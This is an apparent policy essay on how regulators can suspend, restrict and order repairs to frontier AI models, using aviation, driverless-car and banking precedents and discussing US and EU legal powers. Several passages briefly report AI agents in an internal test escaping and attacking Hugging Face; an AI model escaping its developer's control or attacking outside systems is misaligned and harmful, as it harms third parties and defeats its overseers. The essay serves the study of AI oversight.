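The FAA could still find reasons to wait. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time, and scaling the estimate down to a fleet of that size gives only about a 1% chance of a crash in the next five months. But the aircraft had been in service for just 17 months and had already crashed once from this cause. If that crash was a fair guide to the rate, the chance of another within five months was about 25%. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but a gap this large was a reason to doubt the lower figure.

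On 10 March 2019, a second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off power to the system, as the instructions required, but could not regain control. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. The aircraft did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

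The FAA's notice to airlines was quick by the timing test, but the repair and its verification would take many months. The case for waiting was that the new instructions would keep passengers safe in the meantime. A temporary safeguard like this needs its own test. Regulators could have put ordinary crews in simulators, without telling them which fault to expect, and counted how many recovered control. Likewise, before an AI regulator lets a flawed model stay online because the developer has added a filter, it should have someone attack the filter.

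A second crash doesn't prove that the decision to wait was unreasonable, since events with a 1% chance do happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead criticize the FAA for letting Boeing check its own aircraft. Better checking might have caught the design flaw before any passengers flew, but after the first crash the FAA would still have had to decide whether to let the fleet fly during the repair.

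The FAA moved much faster in 2024. On 5 January, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines began returning the aircraft to service within days, months before Boeing produced its wider quality plan.

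The memory of 2019 probably made the FAA less patient, but the second decision was also easier. The fault was physical, an inspector could check each aircraft in hours, and the order left other versions of the 737 MAX flying. In 2018, every MAX had the same software, so no inspection could have cleared some aircraft and kept others grounded. A flaw in an AI model resembles the 2018 case because every user runs the same model, so the regulator has to look for parts of the model's use that it can restrict.

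### Graduated restrictions

California learned the value of partial restrictions from regulating driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise officials did not show it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting, and it received the full video ten days later. Cruise disputed this. If the DMV was right, it lacked the full video for nearly half of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. Incomplete reports use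 up time in which a regulator could prevent the next accident.

Cruise could still test its cars with a human driver on board. This exception was sensible because the company needed to test any repair, and the driver could take over if it failed. The DMV had already tried a milder restriction that August, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, when it asked the company to halve its fleet in the city and the company agreed.

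Rules that the DMV first proposed in 2025 add steps between a warning and a suspension. They allow the DMV to limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. A company whose cars drive poorly in fog could lose permission to drive in fog without having to stop operating altogether.

An AI regulator could limit a model in similar ways. It could cap how many agents run at once, restrict a dangerous ability to customers the developer has vetted, or disconnect the model from the internet. Each limit needs a reason tied to the failure. Cutting internet access, for example, won't stop users from extracting the model's instructions for making a pathogen.

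Restricting customers' access to a model does not reduce the danger from the developer's own use of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so an order covering only public access would not have stopped them. Emergency powers for AI need to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

### Interim measures in Europe

The European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it.

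Under the second condition, danger alone is not enough for the Commission to use Article 5(3). Suppose a developer does everything the Act requires and an outside researcher then discovers that the model can shut down hospital computers. The Commission would first have to argue that the developer's risk assessment was inadequate. It would probably succeed in an obvious case, since the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. In a less obvious case, lawyers could spend days arguing over whether the assessment was adequate, which has little to do with how soon somebody might attack a hospital.

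Article 5(3) does not limit how long interim measures can last, require the Commission to offer a hearing first, or specify when it must lift them. General principles of EU law would fill some of these gaps, because measures must be proportionate and developers can ask the EU courts to suspend them.

Interim measures under the later regulation could also be awkward to enforce. The AI Act's list of finable conduct doesn't mention them, so the Commission might also have to issue a request under Article 93, which it can back with a fine. A developer could argue that the Commission had no right to create such a strong power in a regulation about procedure. No court has yet decided either point.

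### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act bill

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. The order could apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while certain safeguards are missing.

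The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too close to wait, the Secretary could skip these steps, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. This is a version of the timing test, although the bill contains no method for estimating the time to harm.

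Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June. The developer has until 11 June to request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the developer requests one on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 July to decide. The order lapses after 45 days, on 16 July, unless the Secretary has issued a final order. A final order issued on 14 July would last 90 days, until 12 October. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

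These deadlines press the regulator to complete its case. It can't avoid them by issuing repeated provisional orders, because a second order on the same activity needs materially different facts. In the earlier example, 45 days would cover the 30-day repair and leave 15 days to verify it.

Every emergency order under the bill must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to rescind it. The order therefore contains the beginnings of a remediation plan. This is good because a developer that knows exactly what to fix can start on the first day.

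Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, the restriction costs $5 million a day, so even a developer that cared only about money would obey. A developer that earned $50 million a day from its model might prefer to pay. The bill therefore makes wilful violations a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

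The bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage excludes some serious harms. If a model were about to help attackers disable a hospital, and ten patients might die as a result, the Secretary could not use section 8. Officials would have to find another law, as they do now.

The Secretary would also need someone to report the danger. Independent verification organisations would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it, but only the largest developers would have to hire such an organisation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the emergency power covers every frontier developer. For smaller developers, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, tips or the news.

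The bill's text may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the bill with Obernolte, was reworking it and might go ahead without him. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, and do not include the emergency power.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a developer that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

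The requirement to keep a working off switch is useful because a shutdown order can't work without one. However, the bill covers only systems that developers offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report about a danger that may call for a shutdown.

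### Mistaken and political shutdowns

Regulators seldom have complete evidence before a disaster. The developer holds most of the relevant data and gains from every day of delay. If officials must prove the danger beyond serious dispute before they act, the harm will often happen first. A short order that forces the developer to produce its evidence can solve this problem while imposing a limited burden.

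But limited costs add up if a regulator is often wrong. Suppose it takes ten models offline for a month each, when each has a 40% chance of having a real flaw. On average, six of those orders will be mistakes, and at $150 million each they will cost $900 million without protecting anyone. Also, if a worrying test result can lead to a shutdown within hours, some developers will run fewer tests or describe the results more vaguely.

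Politics makes errors more likely. The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce at any time, so the Secretary could use a safety order to punish a company that had angered the White House or to help its competitor. Anthropic objected to the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, saying the government had found only a minor problem. Outsiders had difficulty judging that dispute because the evidence was secret.

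The FRONTIER Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, contains some protections against abuse. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. But an official could try to avoid section 8 by citing a different ground, such as export control, and arguing that catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of the reason.

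Other protections are weaker than they look. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wants to avoid assessments has a reason not to publish any methods. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary has chosen, conducts the developer's first hearing. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken order could last 45 days without a judge examining the evidence.

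Congress could fix much of this without slowing the response to a real emergency. It could require the Under Secretary, or a technical expert from outside the department, to certify within a few days of an order that the evidence behind it is credible. A judge could then review only that question while the order stays in force. The government could also compensate developers for orders that had no reasonable basis, which would make officials consider a restriction's cost as well as its benefits.

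Political pressure can also stop a regulator from acting when it should. Lau and colleagues describe criticism of the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that officials suspected of smuggling restricted chips. In November 2026, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family had influenced his decisions. The department said it had followed proper procedure. Whatever the investigation finds, the same department would decide whether to issue emergency orders against some of Nvidia's largest customers.

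Timid regulators can do similar damage without any improper motive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An official who shuts down a safe model will immediately anger the company, but one who waits will usually get no complaints, because most small risks never become disasters.

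Reviewers should judge emergency decisions by what officials knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this standard for decisions inside AI companies, and it suits regulators equally well. If an official restricted a model because of a credible test result, and a better test later cleared the model, the restriction was still reasonable, and the official should lift it quickly. An official who ignored the same result deserves criticism even if the model turned out to be safe.

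### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of these emergency powers depend on somebody still being able to switch the model off. A developer can do this when it runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. It can block one customer, or it can remove a feature or stop the whole service for everyone.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator's order to withdraw the model can't remove every copy. The weights are files, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring or filters. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't reach the copies on thousands of private machines and may not know who has them.

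In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept downloading and modifying the model.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bill extends an emergency order to modified versions of a model. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them to do what it forbids. A stranger who downloaded the weights a month before the order and works alone would not obviously belong to any of these groups, and might live in another country. Officials could ask cloud companies not to run the model, and could warn likely targets to strengthen their defences. These steps can reduce the harm, especially because the largest models need expensive hardware, but they don't recover weights that people have already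 downloaded.

A published model effectively can't be repaired, so the regulator has to apply the timing test before publication, by asking what would happen if a serious flaw came to light a year later. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it beforehand. They add that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

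Another bill would require a government check before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes little sense for models whose weights will be published, because the weights can't be recalled afterward and waiting another week wouldn't rule out a later release.

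Publishing weights can still be reasonable. Outside researchers use them to find flaws, small companies can build on them without depending on a large one, and a model that is no more capable than those already public adds little danger. A developer can reduce the risk by offering a new model as an online service for several months before it publishes the weights. If users find a serious flaw in that time, the developer can still switch the model off. The regulator should be strictest about skipped tests and weak safeguards just before the developer publishes the weights.

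Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that no one has decided the model is safe to share. If inspectors find that outsiders could copy the weights of a highly dangerous model, the time to harm is the time a competent thief would need, which may be a single night. A 30-day plan to improve security is then too slow. The developer should first disconnect the computers that hold the weights from outside networks, even if this interrupts its service, and then carry out the plan.

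## How much freedom should the developer keep?

When a regulator orders a developer to disconnect certain computers from outside networks, it dictates the method. It could instead set a goal, such as preventing theft of the model weights, and let the developer choose the method. Or it could ask the developer for a plan and decide whether it is good enough. For serious AI failures, this third approach will usually work best. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but they can save money by choosing a weak fix, so someone else has to check their choice.

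### Three types of rule

Legislators face the same choice when they write safety rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule. A method rule prescribes what a company does, such as which filter it fits to a chimney. An outcome rule limits the result, such as how much smoke leaves the chimney. A planning rule, which the paper calls "management-based regulation", requires the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Usually the company must then follow the plan.

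In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture imposed a rule requiring meat plants to find the points in their process where they can control contamination and choose a safe limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Each plant also has to decide in advance what staff will do if they miss a limit.

The table applies the three types of rule to the network test from the constructed case.

| Rule | Example | What counts as a failure | What the regulator can demand |
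|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Run this test 100 times before each release | Not running it, even if the model is harmless | The missing test |
| Outcome | Release no model that can break into a protected network without human help | Releasing such a model, even after careful testing | A safe model, by any means |
| Planning | Write a plan for finding and controlling the risk of break-ins, and follow it | Having no plan or a poor one, or departing from it | A better plan, or the missed steps |

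Under the method rule, the regulator only has to prove that the company skipped the test. Under the outcome rule, the regulator has no case until somebody tests the model and finds that it can break into networks. Under the planning rule, the company may have committed two failures, since it broke its plan and its release procedure let staff ship a model with a test outstanding. The regulator can then demand a better procedure as well as the missing test.

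California's SB 53 is mainly a planning rule, since it requires large developers to write and follow their own frameworks. Massachusetts, by contrast, requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In a 1997 survey by Becker and Geiser, which Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects. But factories often save money by using fewer chemicals, whereas a safety test that delays a launch usually costs a developer money, so an AI regulator has to be able to enforce the plan.

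### Why developers need some freedom

Coglianese and Lazer argue that method rules work if companies resemble each other and their technology changes slowly, and that outcome rules work if officials can easily measure the result. Frontier AI meets neither condition, because developers keep changing their methods and the most important result to measure is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules for this situation. Some duties are simpler. For example, a fixed deadline works well for incident reports because anyone can check whether the developer met it.

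Prescribed methods can quickly become outdated. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique in which people rate a model's answers. A developer that found a safer technique would still have to use the old one until officials changed the rule.

Companies may also stop looking for better methods once they have paid for the required one. Coglianese and Lazer note that factories that must install a particular pollution control may rely on it and never redesign their processes to use fewer toxic chemicals. An AI developer that must install a particular filter might likewise neglect the training that would make the filter unnecessary.

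Prescribed methods tend to favour large companies too. A $5 million test costs a developer that earns $500 million 1% of its revenue, but costs one that earns $50 billion only 0.01%. If officials copy the test from the largest developer, its smaller rivals also have to pay to change their procedures.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A developer's freedom also depends on whether its duties apply to each model or to the company as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want frontier AI laws to cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year. Their main objection to thresholds based on training computation is that it is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell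 below the threshold in a California bill of that year.

A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps updating its models and combining them with other software. It can also create danger without changing a model, for example by failing to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

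This approach would avoid some arguments about what counts as a failure. When Google updated Deep Think, Google's duty to run new evaluations depended on whether the update was a "material increase in performance". One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestions is that a developer regularly report any major new abilities it has found and the tests it used to look for them, whether or not it considers the model new. The regulator could also demand repairs to the company's security or release procedures, where many faults begin.

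A company covered by regulation could keep a lot of freedom or very little. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to constant inspections like those in nuclear power, and they don't choose between them. They also admit that a spending threshold would miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities became cheap to build.

### Private regulators

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, would also let developers choose their regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer may sign up with one of them, which audits it every year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model can't sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

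The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so victims of an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack could still sue.

Ball distrusts a single government regulator partly because it would depend on the companies' expertise and might come to share their views. He also expects teachers, lawyers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatens to lobby the regulator for rules that protect their jobs. He thinks competing private bodies would adopt new technology faster and find cheaper ways to check compliance.

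Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer that uses it. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body that attracts careless ones. But there are so few frontier developers that one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might never dare to use this power. It would be like the broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants it only for serious misconduct, so the commission would need milder penalties for everything else.

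Joining is also voluntary, so the developers that most need supervision could stay out. The proposed FRONTIER Act would not give the largest developers that choice.

### How developers can misuse their freedom

A developer that writes its own plan can make the plan easy to meet, or loosen a good one when competitors catch up. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. But if every developer had such a clause, a single release without those safeguards could lead all of them to weaken their frameworks.

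Companies may also avoid learning about dangers that they would have to fix. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that sees a 10% chance that a safety study will find a way to save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. But there might also be a 10% chance that the study reveals an improvement that only helps the public, and that the regulator makes the company spend $2 million on it. The company would then lose $100,000 on average, plus the cost of the study, so it won't do the study. A law that only made developers keep voluntary promises would discourage them from looking for dangers in the same way, so the law must also require them to look.

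*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with monitoring. A company that watches its AI agents closely collects evidence that a regulator can use against it, while a company that barely watches them can claim ignorance. A regulator should therefore treat inadequate monitoring as a failure in its own right.

Companies can also comply mostly on paper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a planning rule for fish processors but could inspect each one only about once a year. In roughly half the inspections, the production line inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the records. FDA data suggested that most processors' plans still broke the rule three years after it took effect. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following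 its plan. Officials at its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review the plans themselves.

Food regulators supervise thousands of plants, but an AI regulator has perhaps ten major developers to supervise, so it can review every developer's framework if it has experts who can recognise a bad one.

An outcome rule seems to avoid these problems, because a company can't satisfy it with paperwork. Reed and colleagues examine such rules in data protection and British financial services, mainly as they apply to companies that use AI. In one case they describe, the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data-protection regulator rejected this defence.

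But regulators often soften outcome rules through their enforcement policies. Reed and colleagues find that these policies often state or imply that a company which followed official guidance will only have to fix the fault. The duty to achieve an outcome then becomes a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but not absolute.

This softening makes sense for fines but not for stopping a danger. If a developer follows all the guidance and its agents escape anyway, it still has to contain them.

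Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier models safe and secure, and add specific rules as regulators learn what works. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that people who reject these assumptions may want more rules from the start. Their approach depends on regulators and outside experts watching developers closely, because a developer could otherwise call almost any practice safe.

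### Should a regulator punish ambitious promises?

Suppose Gamma's framework promises twelve safety tests before every release, and Delta's promises three. Gamma, in a hurry, runs eleven of its tests, while Delta runs all three. Under SB 53 only Gamma has broken the law, although it tested its model far more thoroughly. Gamma's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise fewer tests in future.

A fine discourages promises only if it is large enough. Suppose the longer list brings Gamma $2 million a year in extra profit from cautious customers, and Gamma estimates a 10% chance each year of accidentally missing a test. A fine of $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, would cost Gamma an average of $100,000 a year, so the promise would still be worthwhile. A $20 million fine would cancel the benefit, and a $50 million fine would lead Gamma to shorten its list. Fines are therefore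 less of a deterrent to promises in California than they could be under a law with European-sized fines, although bad publicity may cost Gamma more than the fine.

Ignoring broken promises would also be a mistake, because customers and regulators rely on them. It would be better to judge both developers against a common minimum, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does when it compares a danger with the level the law allows. If the minimum were six tests, Delta's failure would be more serious, even though it kept its promise. If Gamma's missing test was one of the six, the regulator should treat it like any other breach of the minimum. If it was an extra test, the regulator should require Gamma either to run it or to tell the public that it didn't, and should fine Gamma only if it hid the omission. Fining a company for claiming twelve tests when it ran eleven discourages lying without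 discouraging promises to exceed the minimum.

California's Attorney General can't hold Delta to such a minimum under SB 53, but he can decide that Gamma's lapse isn't worth a lawsuit, or ask the court for a small penalty.

A minimum also has to keep up with the technology. *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, by Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen, proposes a "rolling-rule regime" for pollution. Local groups choose their own methods and report their results, and regulators use the reports to revise the minimum standards periodically. An AI regulator could add one of Gamma's tests to the minimum after the test had found real dangers in several models. The regulator should ask for that evidence first, because Gamma would benefit from any rule that made its rivals pay for tests Gamma already runs.

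### Who has to prove that an unusual method works?

Suppose official guidance recommends that human experts spend two weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards. A developer instead uses an automated attacker that makes millions of attempts over a weekend. It might find more weaknesses than the experts would, or it might find the same one repeatedly.

The FDA has dealt with a similar question about food. Its guidance lets processors use other safety measures if they establish scientifically that these give an equivalent level of assurance. The guidance isn't binding, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding.

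Safety cases apply the same principle to a whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that companies followed design rules without thinking about safety as a whole.

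With a safety case, the developer can choose its methods but has to defend both the methods and its framework. Delta would have to show that it had run its three tests and explain why passing them meant that the model was safe enough. To show that a model can't cause a catastrophe, a developer might list the abilities that a catastrophe would require and present test results for each.

It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof, because it has the data and chose the unusual method. But if the standard of proof is too high, developers will keep using the recommended method even when they have a better one. The regulator should therefore compare the new method with the recommended one rather than expect it to be perfect. Engineers could plant 50 known weaknesses in a copy of the model and count how many each method finds. If experts using the recommended method find 35 and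 the new automated attacker finds 38, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the new method looks about as good. It would still be unacceptable if it missed the weaknesses that let users obtain instructions for a biological weapon.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases create false confidence, because it is hard to write a good one or spot a bad one. Nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous AI systems are safe, so requiring a convincing safety case for them could amount to a ban until researchers find a way. People who expect such systems to be catastrophic will welcome that, while those who expect large benefits will favor a lower standard.

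The developer should bear the burden of proof when it wants to release a dangerous model, but a regulator that wants to fine the developer still has to prove a breach. If the developer disclosed its method in advance and the evidence is unclear, the regulator can delay the release without punishing anyone.

The company that skipped the network test also had an argument, since its engineers thought the model differed little from one that had passed. If they had written this down before release, with evidence of how similar the models were, the regulator could have judged it as an alternative method. An argument deserves much less weight if lawyers write it after a former employee has complained.

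### When to dictate the method

A regulator can improve a developer's repairs even if it is worse at designing them. Suppose the developer's repairs work 80% of the time and the regulator's own would work 60% of the time. If the regulator reviews the developer's plans, catches half of the bad ones and has them corrected, the success rate rises to 90%. Dictating a repair would then make sense only if it would work more than 90% of the time.

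Review is still valuable if the developer cares mainly about cost and its repairs work only half the time. If reviewers catch half of the bad plans, the success rate rises to 75%, compared with 60% for the regulator's own repairs. But if they catch only a tenth, the rate is 55%, and the regulator should dictate the repair. These rates hold only if reviewers never reject a good plan and every correction works, so the real advantage of review is smaller.

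Review also takes time. If harm could occur before the review is finished, the regulator should restrict the model in the meantime instead of rushing to design a repair itself.

The table sets out a test for how much freedom to leave the developer. One case can call for all three approaches.

| The regulator should | When | In the skipped-test case |
|---|---|---|
| Set only the goal | Somebody can check the result before serious harm could follow | The company must show within ten days whether the model can break into a protected network |
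| Approve the developer's method | Several methods might work, but nobody might notice a bad choice until it caused serious harm | The company proposes a new release procedure and waits for approval before its next release |
| Dictate the method | One method is clearly better and unlikely to date soon, or the developer's own plan has failed | An outside evaluator runs a named test before every release |

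Some security measures, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, already meet the condition for dictating a method. More duties will meet it as researchers learn which evaluations find real dangers. Schuett and colleagues expect this change from principles to rules. A developer also has a weak claim to choose the next plan if it refuses to propose one or if its plan fails twice.

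A dictated method should address the failure that led to the order, so that lobbyists can't use the order to protect their own industries. The method should expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it, and the developer should be able to replace it with one it has shown to be at least as good. The developer's general duty to control the danger should remain in force. Otherwise, the developer could follow the order exactly, notice that the method wasn't working and say nothing.

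## When do remediation plans work?

Remediation plans work best when the company goes without something it values until it finishes the repair, and when someone outside the company checks the work. Regulators of banks, aircraft makers and drug companies have used such plans for decades, with mixed results. Like an AI regulator, they deal with companies that know their own products better than any inspector does.

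### What a usable plan contains

A usable plan identifies the cause of the failure, the steps that will remove it, one person responsible and a date for each step. It also needs an interim safeguard, a test of completion and a stated consequence for delay. The table shows an example plan for the hypothetical case of the skipped network test.

| Part of the plan | In the skipped-test case |
|---|---|
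| Cause | Product managers could approve a release without seeing the test results |
| Steps | Run the test; change the release software so that it blocks any model with a test outstanding |
| Owner | The head of security, who has the authority to delay a release |
| Dates | Test finished by day 10; new release software working by day 30 |
| Interim safeguard | The model can't connect to outside networks until it passes |
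| Test of completion | An outside evaluator tries to release a dummy model with a test missing, and the software stops it |
| Consequence of delay | The company releases no new model until the evaluator has confirmed the repair |

Companies can easily misidentify the cause of a violation. If a company decides that its engineers forgot to run a test, it will send them a reminder, which won't help if they skipped the test because their managers earn bonuses for launching on time. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff usually accepted explanations from American Airlines that missed the real cause.

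A remediation plan should count as complete only when the danger is gone. Any company can finish a step like "Train all engineers in the release policy" on time, but the regulator still won't know whether somebody could release an untested model.

Regulators should also expect companies to miss some deadlines. If a plan has five independent steps and the company has a 90% chance of finishing each on time, the chance that it finishes all five on time is about 59%. The plan should therefore mark the deadlines that matter most for safety, so that a late staff training course doesn't get the same response as a late safety test.

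### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had supervised it. In April 2023, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, that criticised the Fed's own work.

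Fed examiners grade their findings by urgency. A "matter requiring attention" is a fault that a bank must fix within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is a more serious fault, or an older one that the bank has neglected. Either way, the bank must respond with a plan, so each finding combines a warning with a demand for remediation. If the bank doesn't make enough progress, the Fed can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which is a private agreement with the bank's board. It can also escalate to a public, binding order.

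Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had issued six findings about its preparations for a sudden loss of deposits, but still rated its management of that risk as satisfactory. In May 2022 they issued three more, about the board, risk management and internal audit. In August they lowered the bank's management rating and began work on a memorandum of understanding. They had not delivered it when the bank failed about seven months later.

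The examiners were even slower to act on interest rate risk. In 2020 and 2021 they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they did not issue a finding about it until November 2022.

According to the review, the bank sometimes responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in its own risk models, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer could do the same by making a test easier or raising the score that counts as dangerous. The developer should therefore need the regulator's consent to change the test that determines whether its remediation plan is complete.

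The review gives several reasons why supervisors hesitated. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years and moved to a different supervisory team, which needed time to form its own view. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching conclusions. Decisions depended on consensus, so examiners kept collecting evidence about problems they had already found. US banking law requires certain responses when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but no such rule applied to an overdue finding.

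Faster escalation might not have saved the bank. Many of the findings concerned its procedures, and a bank can improve its stress tests without selling any bonds. A memorandum in the autumn of 2022 would have helped only if it had made the bank reduce its exposure or find more reliable funding. By then interest rates had risen steeply, so the bank would have taken large losses if it had sold its bonds.

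### The argument over bank findings

US bank regulators have since moved towards issuing fewer findings. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervise banks, proposed a rule to limit them. Under the proposal, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank had broken a banking law or engaged in an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material harm to its finances. Examiners could still offer suggestions, but the bank would not have to follow them.

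The same month, the Fed told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. It also told them to close findings promptly, and to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a repair if the auditors had a satisfactory rating. Since early 2026, another Fed change has let a large bank count as "well managed" even if one of its three main ratings is deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had one deficient rating, for governance, after its August 2022 downgrade.

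Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argues that examiners and managers overlook the largest risks when they spend their time on minor procedural faults. Silicon Valley Bank is some evidence for her view, since the risk that destroyed it was simple and examiners were slow to issue a finding about it. A board with 31 problems to fix may also fix the easiest ones first.

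Barr, who remained a Fed governor, opposed the change to the ratings and warned against weakening supervision. Bad management usually appears before financial losses, and a bank can be profitable for years while it takes on too much risk. If examiners have to wait until they can connect a weakness to material financial harm, they may not have time to get it fixed.

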